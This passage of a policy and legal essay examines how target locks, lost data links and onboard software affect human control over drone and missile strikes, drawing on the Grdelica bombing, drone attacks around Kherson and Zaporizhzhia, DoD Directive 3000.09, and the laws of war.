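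The operator probably had longer than that. A German newspaper later reported that NATO had shown the cockpit video at three times its real speed. A NATO spokesman told Amnesty International that analysts sped up tapes because they had so many to watch. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied the footage, concluded that the operator had considerably more time to react and had aimed at the train on purpose. The ICTY committee disagreed that the operator had targeted the train deliberately, because the crosshairs stayed on the bridge throughout. It thought that even on Wenz's timing, the operator probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

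In those seconds the operator had to notice the train, decide to give up the attack and divert the bomb. Noticing the train was harder because the operator had to concentrate on the aim point on the bridge, in a picture that showed only a small area around it. Amnesty International argued that NATO should have checked the line for trains before the attack, since an aircraft could have flown over it and the crew might then have waited for the train to cross. Such a check would probably have protected the passengers better than the video link did.

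The crew knew that they had hit a train when they dropped the second bomb. According to Clark, the pilot believed he still had to complete his mission, circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge. Smoke covered the target, and the train had slid forward. But Wenz estimated that the bridge was 50 metres long, so any aim point on it would have been close to the train. The pilot had time to reconsider during the turn, but his understanding of the mission seems to have mattered more than what he had just seen on the screen.

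The committee's members disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless but agreed that the tribunal should not investigate it. Amnesty International said the crew should have stopped, because the law requires attackers to cancel an attack in some circumstances.

### Live video around Kherson

Since the summer of 2024, Russian drone operators have attacked civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson with small quadcopters, watching live video and controlling the drones from up to 25 kilometres away, according to Human Rights Watch. The operators have had both time and a clear picture. In January 2025, two drones approached a 47-year-old woman walking her dog. She tried to hide under a bush, and explosives landed on either side of her. She survived with a concussion and shrapnel wounds.

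Her account appears in *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a UN body. The commission interviewed 91 people from the area and examined more than 300 videos of attacks, many from Telegram channels linked to the Russian units involved. It concluded that the operators could see their targets well and knew they were civilians. It found that the attacks were war crimes and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

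That October, a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) extended these findings to an area stretching over 300 kilometres. Local authorities there had counted more than 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024. All the types of drone used in these attacks had live cameras, which the commission wrote left "no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators". Some operators used the link to keep attacking the same place, setting houses on fire and then keeping drones overhead to prevent anyone from putting out the flames.

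Most of the drones in the commission's first report dropped explosives and could fly home, and only a few flew into their targets. The evidence is therefore mainly about operators with live video and has little bearing on fibre or trackers. This makes the attacks a good test of whether a connected operator shows better judgement, because the operators chose when to release the explosives, and no tracker had drifted or link failed.

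People who post videos of attacks probably choose the clearest ones, so the videos cannot show what proportion of all Russian drone operators behave this way. The commission also could not reach a conclusion about Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks, because it had no access to occupied territory and Russia did not answer its questions. Neither problem greatly weakens its finding about the attacks it documented, since it also had interviews with victims and witnesses.

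Right up to impact, a live link helps an operator who wants to spare civilians, but it also makes it easier for one who wants to kill them to follow a person who runs or wait until somebody comes outside. How operators use it depends on their orders and values, and on whether anyone punishes attacks on civilians. The link can help with punishment because operators or their commanders can save the video. Around Kherson, the attackers' own footage became some of the strongest evidence against them. A Javelin sends no video back after launch, so investigators would have no such record of its last seconds.

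## When is a target selected by the operator?

A pilot with a live link can keep checking a target until impact. If the link fails, the pilot's main control is having already chosen the target. US policy gives that choice a lot of weight. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve a weapon that can select its own targets, both before development and before it enters service. Most exceptions are for defensive systems.

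### The Pentagon's wording

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups", which must "have been selected by an operator".

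An autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what people intend it to do, so a weapon could meet both definitions if its software can select targets but its users never intend to use that function.

Selecting a target means identifying it for attack. An operator can also select a specific target group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a group. Software may find and track possible targets, point them out, time the shot and steer the weapon, as long as an operator controls the decision about what to attack.

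The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also covers fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions, if they rely on tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, its acquisition basket contains only targets an operator has selected. With a missile that searches for its target in flight, nobody marks anything in the seeker's picture, so the operator's selection depends on sending the missile to the right place at the right time. The directive does not set a minimum probability.

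The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides manually, including wire-guided and laser-guided ones. This exempts TOW and the laser-guided Hellfire but not Javelin. It arguably also exempts an FPV drone that a pilot steers by hand until impact, though adding a target lock could change that.

The main definition has barely changed since the directive's first version in 2012. That version referred to a "human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The 2023 text omits "human" but defines an operator as a person, so software cannot be the operator. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that it was not a major policy change and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

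The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering a new version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days and required yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the definitions may have changed since.

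### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons in its 2021 position as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target and the precise time or place of the strike.

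Suppose a commander fires a missile towards a stretch of sea where only one ship ought to be, and the missile attacks the first large ship it detects. Under the Pentagon's clause, careful planning can make the missile semi-autonomous. The Red Cross definition has no such exception, so the missile appears to be autonomous because a match with a profile triggers the strike. But a commander who knows which ship is there could argue that he chose it.

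Governments have discussed a common definition of autonomous weapons for about a decade in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A draft that their expert group discussed in 2025 describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and attack it, without human intervention in those tasks. This wording leaves it unclear whether an operator who marks an area for the weapon to search has taken part in selecting the target.

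Halfway through the treaty's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" on the last. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.

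The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November the states could not agree to start negotiating. Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called the outcome an "empty agreement". Just Security attributes much of the slow progress to disagreement over definitions.

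### From a checked lock to a marked area

The definitions agree that a Javelin missile is semi-autonomous when the gunner identifies a tank, fits the track gates around it and checks the lock before firing, because the gunner has selected an individual target. If the tracker then jumps to another tank, the Pentagon calls the result an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The missile remains semi-autonomous because nobody intended the jump.

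A pilot who locks on in flight has also selected a target, even if the drone took off without one, provided that the picture is good enough for him to recognise it. The case is less clear when software moves the pilot's mark to a nearby car, as Mex described. The pilot has then selected that car only if he can see the new mark and has time to reject it.

Suppose an operator knows from a reconnaissance report that a tank is parked in a wood, and sends a missile to search the wood and attack a tank. If there is only one tank in the wood, marking the wood amounts to marking the tank. But this depends on the number of tanks there, which can change after launch without the operator knowing.

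The size of the acquisition basket makes a big difference. Suppose that other vehicles the seeker might attack are scattered at random, with an average of two per square kilometre. A circular basket with a radius of r kilometres then contains 2πr² of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

P = exp(−2πr²)

The chance is about 78 percent with a basket radius of 200 metres and about 37 percent with a radius of 400 metres. These numbers are invented, and real vehicles bunch together on roads and in columns. A small basket is safer for everybody else, but the tank may have left it by the time the missile arrives. A unit can improve its chances with fresher reports and shorter flights. But the directive sets no minimum, so a missile would still seem to count as semi-autonomous if its users had done their best and reached only 37 percent.

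If a reconnaissance crew has watched five tanks drive into a wood, the operator can select all five as a group, and the directive allows the missile to choose which one to hit. But an operator who fires into the wood knowing only that the enemy often hides tanks there has selected a place and a type of target. A type alone is not a specific target group, and the directive does not define whether limiting it to a bounded area makes it one.

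Just Security discusses a harder example, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour can travel almost 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search about 140 square kilometres. They may be unable to distinguish the original tanks from others of the same model. The article says that attacking individual tanks at that point would arguably break the link with the commander's judgement, and it calls on the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a target group must be.

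The Exocets that hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor in 1982 raise a similar problem. The Argentine pilots had selected the ship as one of their targets if they chose the British group as a whole, but not if they chose the carrier Hermes. The missiles would have behaved the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from their flight alone whether a person selected the ship they hit.

A tracker that loses a truck behind trees and re-acquires the same truck is still carrying out the operator's choice. If it resumes on a different truck, the weapon's category depends on what the designers intended. If they wrote the software to look only for the original truck, it made a mistake. If they wrote it to take any nearby truck after a loss, the weapon could hit the same wrong truck, but it would no longer fit the definition of semi-autonomous, because they intended it to attack things that no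 operator had selected.

For both categories, the directive also requires a weapon to end an attack or get more input from the operator if it cannot complete the attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the operator's intentions. Once the link has failed, the weapon can only end the attack. This rule could stop a drone from searching a wide area for a lost truck. It offers much less protection when the tracker jumps to a truck ten metres away, because the attack would still be within the time and area limits and the software would not detect the error.

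### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was fleeing, and two men. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* names the men as Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

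The fullest account is by Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that operators had programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, software chose which object to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

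Investigators examined debris from this attack and others in the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas, so an operator could not have steered them by radio or approved a target. They also carried Jetson Orin modules, small computers made by the American company Nvidia that cost a few hundred dollars. Some of the drones had failed to explode, and officials showed Times reporters the remains of two. The reporters photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. Nvidia does not sell the modules in Russia, but resellers do.

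Ukrainian officials said the computer in the Zaporizhzhia attack was not encrypted. They found stored images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. It also notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

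The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that no person was controlling the drone at the end. But they don't show that software selected a target, because a drone that flies to a stored location would be just as silent. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module alone seems weaker evidence than Bondar suggests, since the same computer can handle navigation or an ordinary target lock. The code is better evidence, but the Times confirmed only the hardware, and the description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials.

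Nobody has shown publicly that the drone had already selected the propane tanks when it hit the wall. It may still have been navigating to the station. The Insider reports that it failed to avoid a nearby building. The Ukrainian account is still probably right about what the drone was built to do. According to Meduza, Ukraine had found similar drones before the attack and says that Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May.

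It is harder to decide who selected the target. If the target was the petrol station, the operators selected it, and the software chose only where to hit it, much as a Javelin's tracker picks a point on a tank. But a petrol station contains many separate objects, such as pumps, propane tanks, a shop, cars and people, and the software had reportedly learned to attack propane tanks as a type. If the drone would also have attacked the propane tanks at a different petrol station that it reached by mistake, it could select targets in the Pentagon's sense, even if the operators intended it for only one station.

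The Red Cross definition probably fits too, since a match with a learned type would have triggered the strike. But the operators knew roughly where the weapon would strike, and they knew much more about the target than someone who sends a weapon to search a whole district.

Calling the drone "fully autonomous" can also draw attention away from somebody's decision to target a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have hit a tank of flammable gas where civilians fill up their cars. Poor navigation seems to have been the immediate cause of the three deaths, but people had sent the weapon there.

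Bondar described the strike as the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also limits the claim to deaths caused by Russia. According to Just Security, a 2021 UN report described an earlier case in Libya in which Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating forces without a data connection to an operator, but the manufacturer denies that the drones were autonomous. In occupied Crimea, Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from those attacks.

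### How the V2U compares

Russia had already deployed another drone, the V2U, that reportedly selects its own targets. It appeared in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. Bondar reports that captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but carried enough computing power to recognise objects. They flew through jamming, chose targets and used visual markings to coordinate with one another.

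The V2U and the Molniya come from separate projects, so evidence about one does not show what the other can do. But in both cases, investigators based their conclusions on the lack of communications equipment, the presence of an onboard computer and the drones' behaviour. If they are right about Zaporizhzhia, Russia has now given a cheap, mass-produced drone an ability it had previously tried on a more specialised one.

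*Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande in July 2026, seems to contradict itself on this point. It concludes in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but in another it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first passage may use a higher standard, under which a drone receives only a goal, then plans its own route, finds the target and decides how to strike it. A drone that follows a programmed route and picks its target at the end would not meet that standard but could still be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Bondar is also the main outside expert in the Times report, so her agreement with it is not independent support for the CSIS assessment.

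### Should intention decide the category?

Defining semi-autonomous weapons by the targets they are intended to hit keeps the category usable, because every seeker can make mistakes. An artillery shell can also kill people nobody meant to hit, but it isn't considered autonomous. If any weapon that might hit an unselected object counted as autonomous, the Javelin would be in the same category as a drone designed to hunt for targets across a city. The Pentagon would then have to put weapons that armies have used for decades through senior review, and a treaty banning autonomous weapons could ban them too.

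According to Kramer, some experts even argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI. A shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what is beneath it, while a weapon with a camera and recognition software could at least make a decision before it strikes. This argument is reasonable for software that calls off attacks but much weaker for software that chooses new targets.

Relying on intention is a problem because it can change while the weapon stays the same. Just Security writes that some weapons able to operate autonomously are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Its example is Anduril's Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, but an army under time pressure could drop that step by changing its instructions.

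The directive provides some protection against this. A weapon with an autonomous mode generally needs senior approval even if it also has a semi-autonomous one. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt from review, and commanders may not use it outside its approved category without permission. The intention is therefore partly documented, and doesn't depend only on what an operator has in mind when using the weapon. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which is also when commanders will most want to remove the operator.

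These safeguards work only inside one government. Other countries cannot easily check what the Pentagon, or the Russian army, intends. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could look for antennas and read code, but they could not learn from either what orders the drone's operators had received. A treaty would therefore need a definition that relies at least partly on what a weapon can do.

A definition that covers only the weapon may also leave out the software that chooses the target. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon's definition to cover both weapons and the software that commands them. Suppose a program at headquarters chooses a truck and sends its position to a drone, which locks onto that truck and no other. The drone does only what a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to do. But if the operator approved the target without really judging it, the program made the choice.

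Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive as a whole an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. That criticism is only partly fair when applied to mistakes after launch. The directive requires realistic testing of both categories and calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". But a weapon's error rate does not affect its category. A missile that hits the wrong vehicle in one attack in three is still semi-autonomous, provided that its makers and users meant it to hit the right one.

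The Pentagon could fix much of this without a new definition. It could limit how often a weapon may hit something that no operator selected, and test weapons against that limit in places with trees, traffic and vehicles similar to the target. The directive already makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for priorities that include minimum reliability thresholds for autonomy in weapons.

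## How much of the operator's judgment still holds at impact

Officials decide a weapon's category long before launch, and it doesn't change in flight, but the operator's reasons for an attack can change. A pilot who locks onto a truck has usually judged which object to hit, what it is, whether they may attack it now, who is nearby, and whether the attack is worth the harm it will probably do. These judgments stay valid for different lengths of time, from seconds to hours.

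### Which judgments go out of date

The operator's choice of object holds for as long as the object exists. The truck that the pilot marked is still the same truck a minute later. This is the only one of the five judgments that a tracker is meant to preserve, although the tracker may drift or jump to something else.

The type of object being targeted also rarely changes during a flight. An army truck full of shells is still an army truck 30 seconds later, so a correct identification remains correct as long as the lock stays on the same truck. But the pilot may have misidentified the truck at the start.

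On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft bombed convoys near Djakovica in Kosovo and killed about 70 to 75 people. According to the ICTY committee, a pilot had seen dark green vehicles of the same shape near a burning house and concluded that they carried Serbian forces. NATO later said that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye. The bombing continued for about an hour and a half before doubts about the convoy led to an order to suspend it. No tracker could have corrected the mistake, because doing so required people to look at the vehicles again between bombs.

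Whether the pilot may still attack can change faster, especially when the target is a person, because a soldier can raise his hands in a second or two. Tank crews need longer because, as Sparrow (2015) notes in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, they typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out. A tank with open hatches still resembles the one the gunner marked, so the lock would probably hold.

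The operator's judgment about who is near the target is often the first to go out of date, because anyone could arrive before the weapon does. The tracker stores no information about these people. At Grdelica, the crosshairs stayed on the intended bridge as the train moved onto it.

The judgment that the attack is worth the harm depends on all the other judgments. If a family walks up to the truck, the pilot might no longer accept the harm, even though the truck is as valuable a target as before. The truck's value can also drop, for instance if another drone has already set it on fire.

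### What can change in a minute

Suppose a drone flies at 120 km/h and loses its link right after designation, so nobody supervises any of the flight. The table shows how far people and cars can travel before it arrives. The last two columns give the chance that nobody new comes near a parked truck in that time, using invented rates of one newcomer every half hour on a country track and one every 30 seconds on a town street. If newcomers arrive at random, the chance that none comes in t seconds is exp(−t/m), where m is the average number of seconds between newcomers.

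| Distance at designation | Flight time | A person walks | A car at 60 km/h drives | Nobody new, country track | Nobody new, town street |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 15 s | 20 m | 250 m | 99% | 61% |
| 1 km | 30 s | 40 m | 500 m | 98% | 37% |
| 2 km | 60 s | 80 m | 1 km | 97% | 14% |

On the country track, all five judgments will probably still be correct after a full minute if the lock holds. The pilot can also check in advance for people who could reach the truck before impact, because in open country they are probably already in view.

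In the town, the judgment about who is nearby has about a 39 percent chance of being out of date after 15 seconds, 63 percent after 30 and 86 percent after 60. The other judgments about the truck usually still hold after 15 seconds, but people hidden in a doorway five metres away could reach the truck in four seconds. The pilot can allow for passers-by when deciding whether the attack is worth the harm, but only if they know roughly how busy the street is. Otherwise, a minute after designation, the pilot can rely on little more than having marked the right truck and recognised what it was.

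A longer flight also enlarges the area that the pilot has to check. If the explosion endangers anyone within 10 metres, a pilot whose drone arrives in 15 seconds needs to know about everyone on foot within 30 metres of the truck, an area nine times as large as the blast area. For a 60-second flight, the distance is 90 metres and the area is 81 times as large as the blast area.

All this assumes the truck is parked. If it is driving at 60 km/h, it will be 250 metres away after 15 seconds, with different people around it. The lock may follow it into a street the pilot has never looked at. The pilot's judgment about who is nearby can then be wrong even if nobody on that street moves.

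A link that lasts longer shortens the unsupervised part of the dive. If the pilot can watch the parked truck in town until the drone is 250 metres away, only 7.5 seconds are unsupervised, and the chance that nobody new arrives after the pilot's last look is 78 percent. But however short the dive, some of the pilot's information may already be old. For example, the judgment about the truck's cargo may depend on a reconnaissance crew having seen soldiers load it 20 minutes before designation.

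### The argument that the operator keeps control

The debate about how much control is enough has largely been about the phrase "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that even its supporters disagree about what it should require. Applied to a target lock, the argument that the operator keeps control runs roughly like this:

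1. A person chose the object, with enough information to judge it.
2. The interval between that choice and impact is short.
3. The software adds no choice of its own.
4. So the person controls the attack, even if nobody can stop it after the handoff.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) give the best-known defence of a view like this in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. They require an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and a properly tested weapon with a trained operator. Someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control, because they know nothing about what they are attacking. A fire-and-forget weapon can meet the standard, provided its operators understand its behaviour and limits.

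Horowitz and Scharre do not require a short interval, but Sparrow explains why one might matter. A weapon is on a "tight leash" if it arrives quickly and can hit only a few targets, all of them already under observation at launch. The person who launches it can make sure that none of them is surrendering. A weapon on a "long leash" may travel or search for so long that nobody can judge the state of whatever it eventually hits. Sparrow is undecided about whether using such a weapon could ever be ethical if it cannot reliably recognise surrender.

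A drone that dives for 15 seconds at one truck on the pilot's screen is very tightly constrained, but time alone is a poor measure of whether the operator's judgment still holds. Sparrow also discusses torpedoes, some of which can run for up to 40 minutes. If a ship surrendered during the run, he would call its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime. Forty minutes on an empty stretch of sea may bring fewer relevant changes than one minute outside a town bakery. *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air Force paper by Cook, proposes a test that considers geography and discernment as well as time, which seems more sensible than a fixed number of seconds.

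The weakest step in the argument for operator control is the claim that software adds no choice. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that weapons are not agents and only "execute processes" for the people who use them. Wood is right that a guided missile doesn't decide where to hit, even if it drifts in a way that nobody foresaw. But the argument for control needs a different claim, that the software doesn't change which object the weapon hits. A track swap makes that claim false, because the weapon hits a second truck that the operator never chose, even though the software didn't choose it in any deep sense either.

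Wood reasonably replies that operators must understand how a weapon can fail and use it only where it is predictable enough for the mission. This keeps responsibility with people. It also means that, to have control, an operator must designate the right truck and have good grounds for expecting the lock to stay on it.

### The argument that control must respond to reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from what makes people responsible for their own actions. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help and know they ought to go, but be unable to. Their mind causes what they do, but it doesn't respond properly to their reasons. The paper argues that human control over a machine can be inadequate in the same way.

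Their first condition for meaningful control is called tracking, which here doesn't mean following an object in an image. A system tracks a reason if a change in that reason would change the system's behavior. In one of their examples, a method of checking for children at a target must detect them if they are there and must not report them if they aren't. The whole system must then act on the result in line with the moral reasons of the people responsible.

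A pilot may attack a truck because it carries shells and nobody else is near. If a child runs up to it while the link works, the pilot can see the child and turn the drone away. The pilot, link and drone together can therefore meet the condition that the weapon respond to the pilot's reasons. Once the link fails, the drone hits the truck whether or not the child is there. Even if the tracker works perfectly, the weapon no longer responds to the pilot's second reason, that nobody else is near.

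Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave correct answers as long as the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. A lock can likewise give good results as long as the truck's appearance coincides with the reasons for attacking it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can follow a person's immediate reasons perfectly while failing the deeper ones. The pilot's immediate aim is to hit that truck, but the deeper aim may be to keep shells from reaching the guns without killing the driver's children.

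One objection to this standard is that it rules out too much, since a rifle bullet would also carry on if a child stepped in front of the target. Horowitz and Scharre raised this objection against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's 2014 call for full awareness of the target area and a way to abort an attack quickly. They argued that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons can be redirected in flight. Almost no weapon has ever met the standard, so failing to meet it can't be what is new about automation.

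Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system can be under meaningful human control without responding perfectly or having a person in control at the last moment. They suggest that a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists could still meet this standard if it had its own lane. Similarly, a target lock could meet it if operators used it only where the reasons for the attack are unlikely to change before impact. A lone tank in a field 15 seconds away would probably qualify, but a truck on a busy street a minute away would not.

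On that reading, the two accounts lead to the same conclusion in the clearest cases. Horowitz and Scharre require enough information for the attack, and a glance provides enough for a 15-second dive at a tank in a field but not for a minute's flight into a town. The disagreement matters more for how to improve weapons. Horowitz and Scharre's approach favours better training and testing, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's also gives designers a reason to build weapons that can detect a newcomer and turn away.

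Their second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This condition can fail even if everyone means well. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who overestimate what it can do. The same could easily happen with a guidance module that soldiers reportedly learn to use in ten seconds. Its engineers may know how often the lock jumps but regard every strike as the pilot's choice, while the pilot thinks a locked target can't be lost.

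### Attempts to make the test more precise

Neither condition is specific enough for an engineer to build from. Three years later, *Meaningful human control* (2021) found that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to meet them. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worked on the tracking condition for cars that hand control back and forth between a human driver and an automated system.

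*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) gives a system an override score of 0 if nobody can abort its action, 0.5 if aborting requires a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. The scale is for cyber weapons, but it suits guided weapons well. A Javelin would get 0, a drone with a target lock and a radio link 0.5, and a fibre-optic drone close to 1. But a rifle bullet would also get 0, so the score doesn't distinguish a weapon that merely can't be recalled from one that can also change targets.

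*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that control is meaningful only if the operator has time to understand new information and make a decision. If someone steps out of a doorway near the end, even a pilot whose link lasts until impact may have only seconds to abort, as the operator did at Grdelica.

People could instead make more judgments before the attack. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports growing agreement that human judgment can come before deployment, but argues that some minimum of human agency is still necessary. Early judgment works well for deciding whether a particular bridge or type of vehicle is worth attacking, but badly for predicting who will be near it when the weapon hits.

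Scholars also disagree about whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control of it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* relays the opposite view, that a system must respond to good reasons and not just to its user's own reasons. On that view, the Russian operators who hunted civilians around Kherson lacked meaningful control. That description seems confusing, because they did exactly what they intended, and it could make them sound less responsible.

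### Bullets and shells

Older projectiles are a good comparison for the interval itself, because they can't be recalled either. A rifle bullet takes under a second to travel 400 metres, and an artillery shell on a long shot can be in the air for about a minute. The artillery crew, like the drone pilot, runs the risk that somebody will walk up to the target in the meantime. If 15 seconds without a way to abort were enough to end human control, artillery crews would not have control over their long shots either.

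A lock that moves to another object is harder to check for in advance than a shell that misses. The shell usually lands near its aim point, and test firings show how widely such shells scatter, so the crew can check that area and hold fire if there is a school in it. A small track drift is similar, but if the lock could jump, the pilot would have to consider the people around every similar vehicle it might jump to.

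Even with a perfect lock, a drone differs from a shell because it follows the target instead of going to a fixed place. If a truck drives out of a crowded farmyard onto an empty road, the drone follows it there, while a shell aimed at the farmyard lands among the people. If the truck drives from the road into a market, the drone follows it into the crowd, while a shell aimed at the road lands on the road.

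A weapon that makes its own mistakes can still do less harm than one that doesn't. Wood imagines an attack on a city headquarters where five to ten civilians work among the soldiers. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and guns would wrongly shoot three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that the attacker should use the drone if the bomb would have been acceptable. A commander choosing between a target lock and a barrage of shells could reason the same way. But Wood's commander has a good estimate of how many civilians the drone will shoot by mistake. A drone crew would need a similar estimate of how often the drone's lock jumps to another vehicle on a street like the one where they plan to attack.

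## Legal duties when the operator designates a target

The laws of war place duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, but they contain no test of meaningful human control. With a target lock, people must meet most of those duties before the handoff. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mostly to wars between states. More than 170 states are parties to it, including Russia and Ukraine, but the United States, Israel and India are not.

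States outside the treaty still have to follow customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. According to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the rules on conducting hostilities exist in customary law as well as in the Protocol, and the customary rules also cover civil wars. In 2005 the ICRC published a numbered list of customary rules, which includes a counterpart to nearly every duty that matters for designation.

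| Duty | Protocol article | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives | 48, 51, 52 | 1, 6, 7 |
| In case of doubt, treat a person or a normally civilian object as civilian | 50, 52 | 6, 10 (weaker) |
| Spare people who are out of combat, for example because they are surrendering or badly wounded | 41 | 47 |
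| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14, 18 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it breaks these rules | 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Review new weapons before using them | 36 | none |

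Customary law is weakest on doubt about a target's status and on weapons review. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) says that an attacker in doubt must assess whether the indications are strong enough to justify an attack, but it cites only Additional Protocol I for the presumption of civilian status. Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to review new weapons. The United States is not a party, but its Army reviews weapons under its own regulations.

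The ICRC's updated *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that "locking on" to a target chosen beforehand does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, and it excludes such weapons from its analysis. The limits the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons therefore don't apply to an ordinary target lock, but the Protocol does. Much of the paper's reasoning about the Protocol is also useful for a drone pilot.

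### Is the van a military objective?

A drone pilot is watching a van on a farm road behind the front. The picture is grainy and the signal is weakening. An hour ago, a reconnaissance crew saw enemy soldiers loading shells into a similar van. If the pilot locks on now, the drone will probably finish the attack without a link.

A van becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, whereas a tank is one by nature. The ICRC's example is a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only during that use. A van that carried shells earlier in the day is therefore not a military objective on that basis alone, unless the crew has evidence that the enemy intends to use it again.

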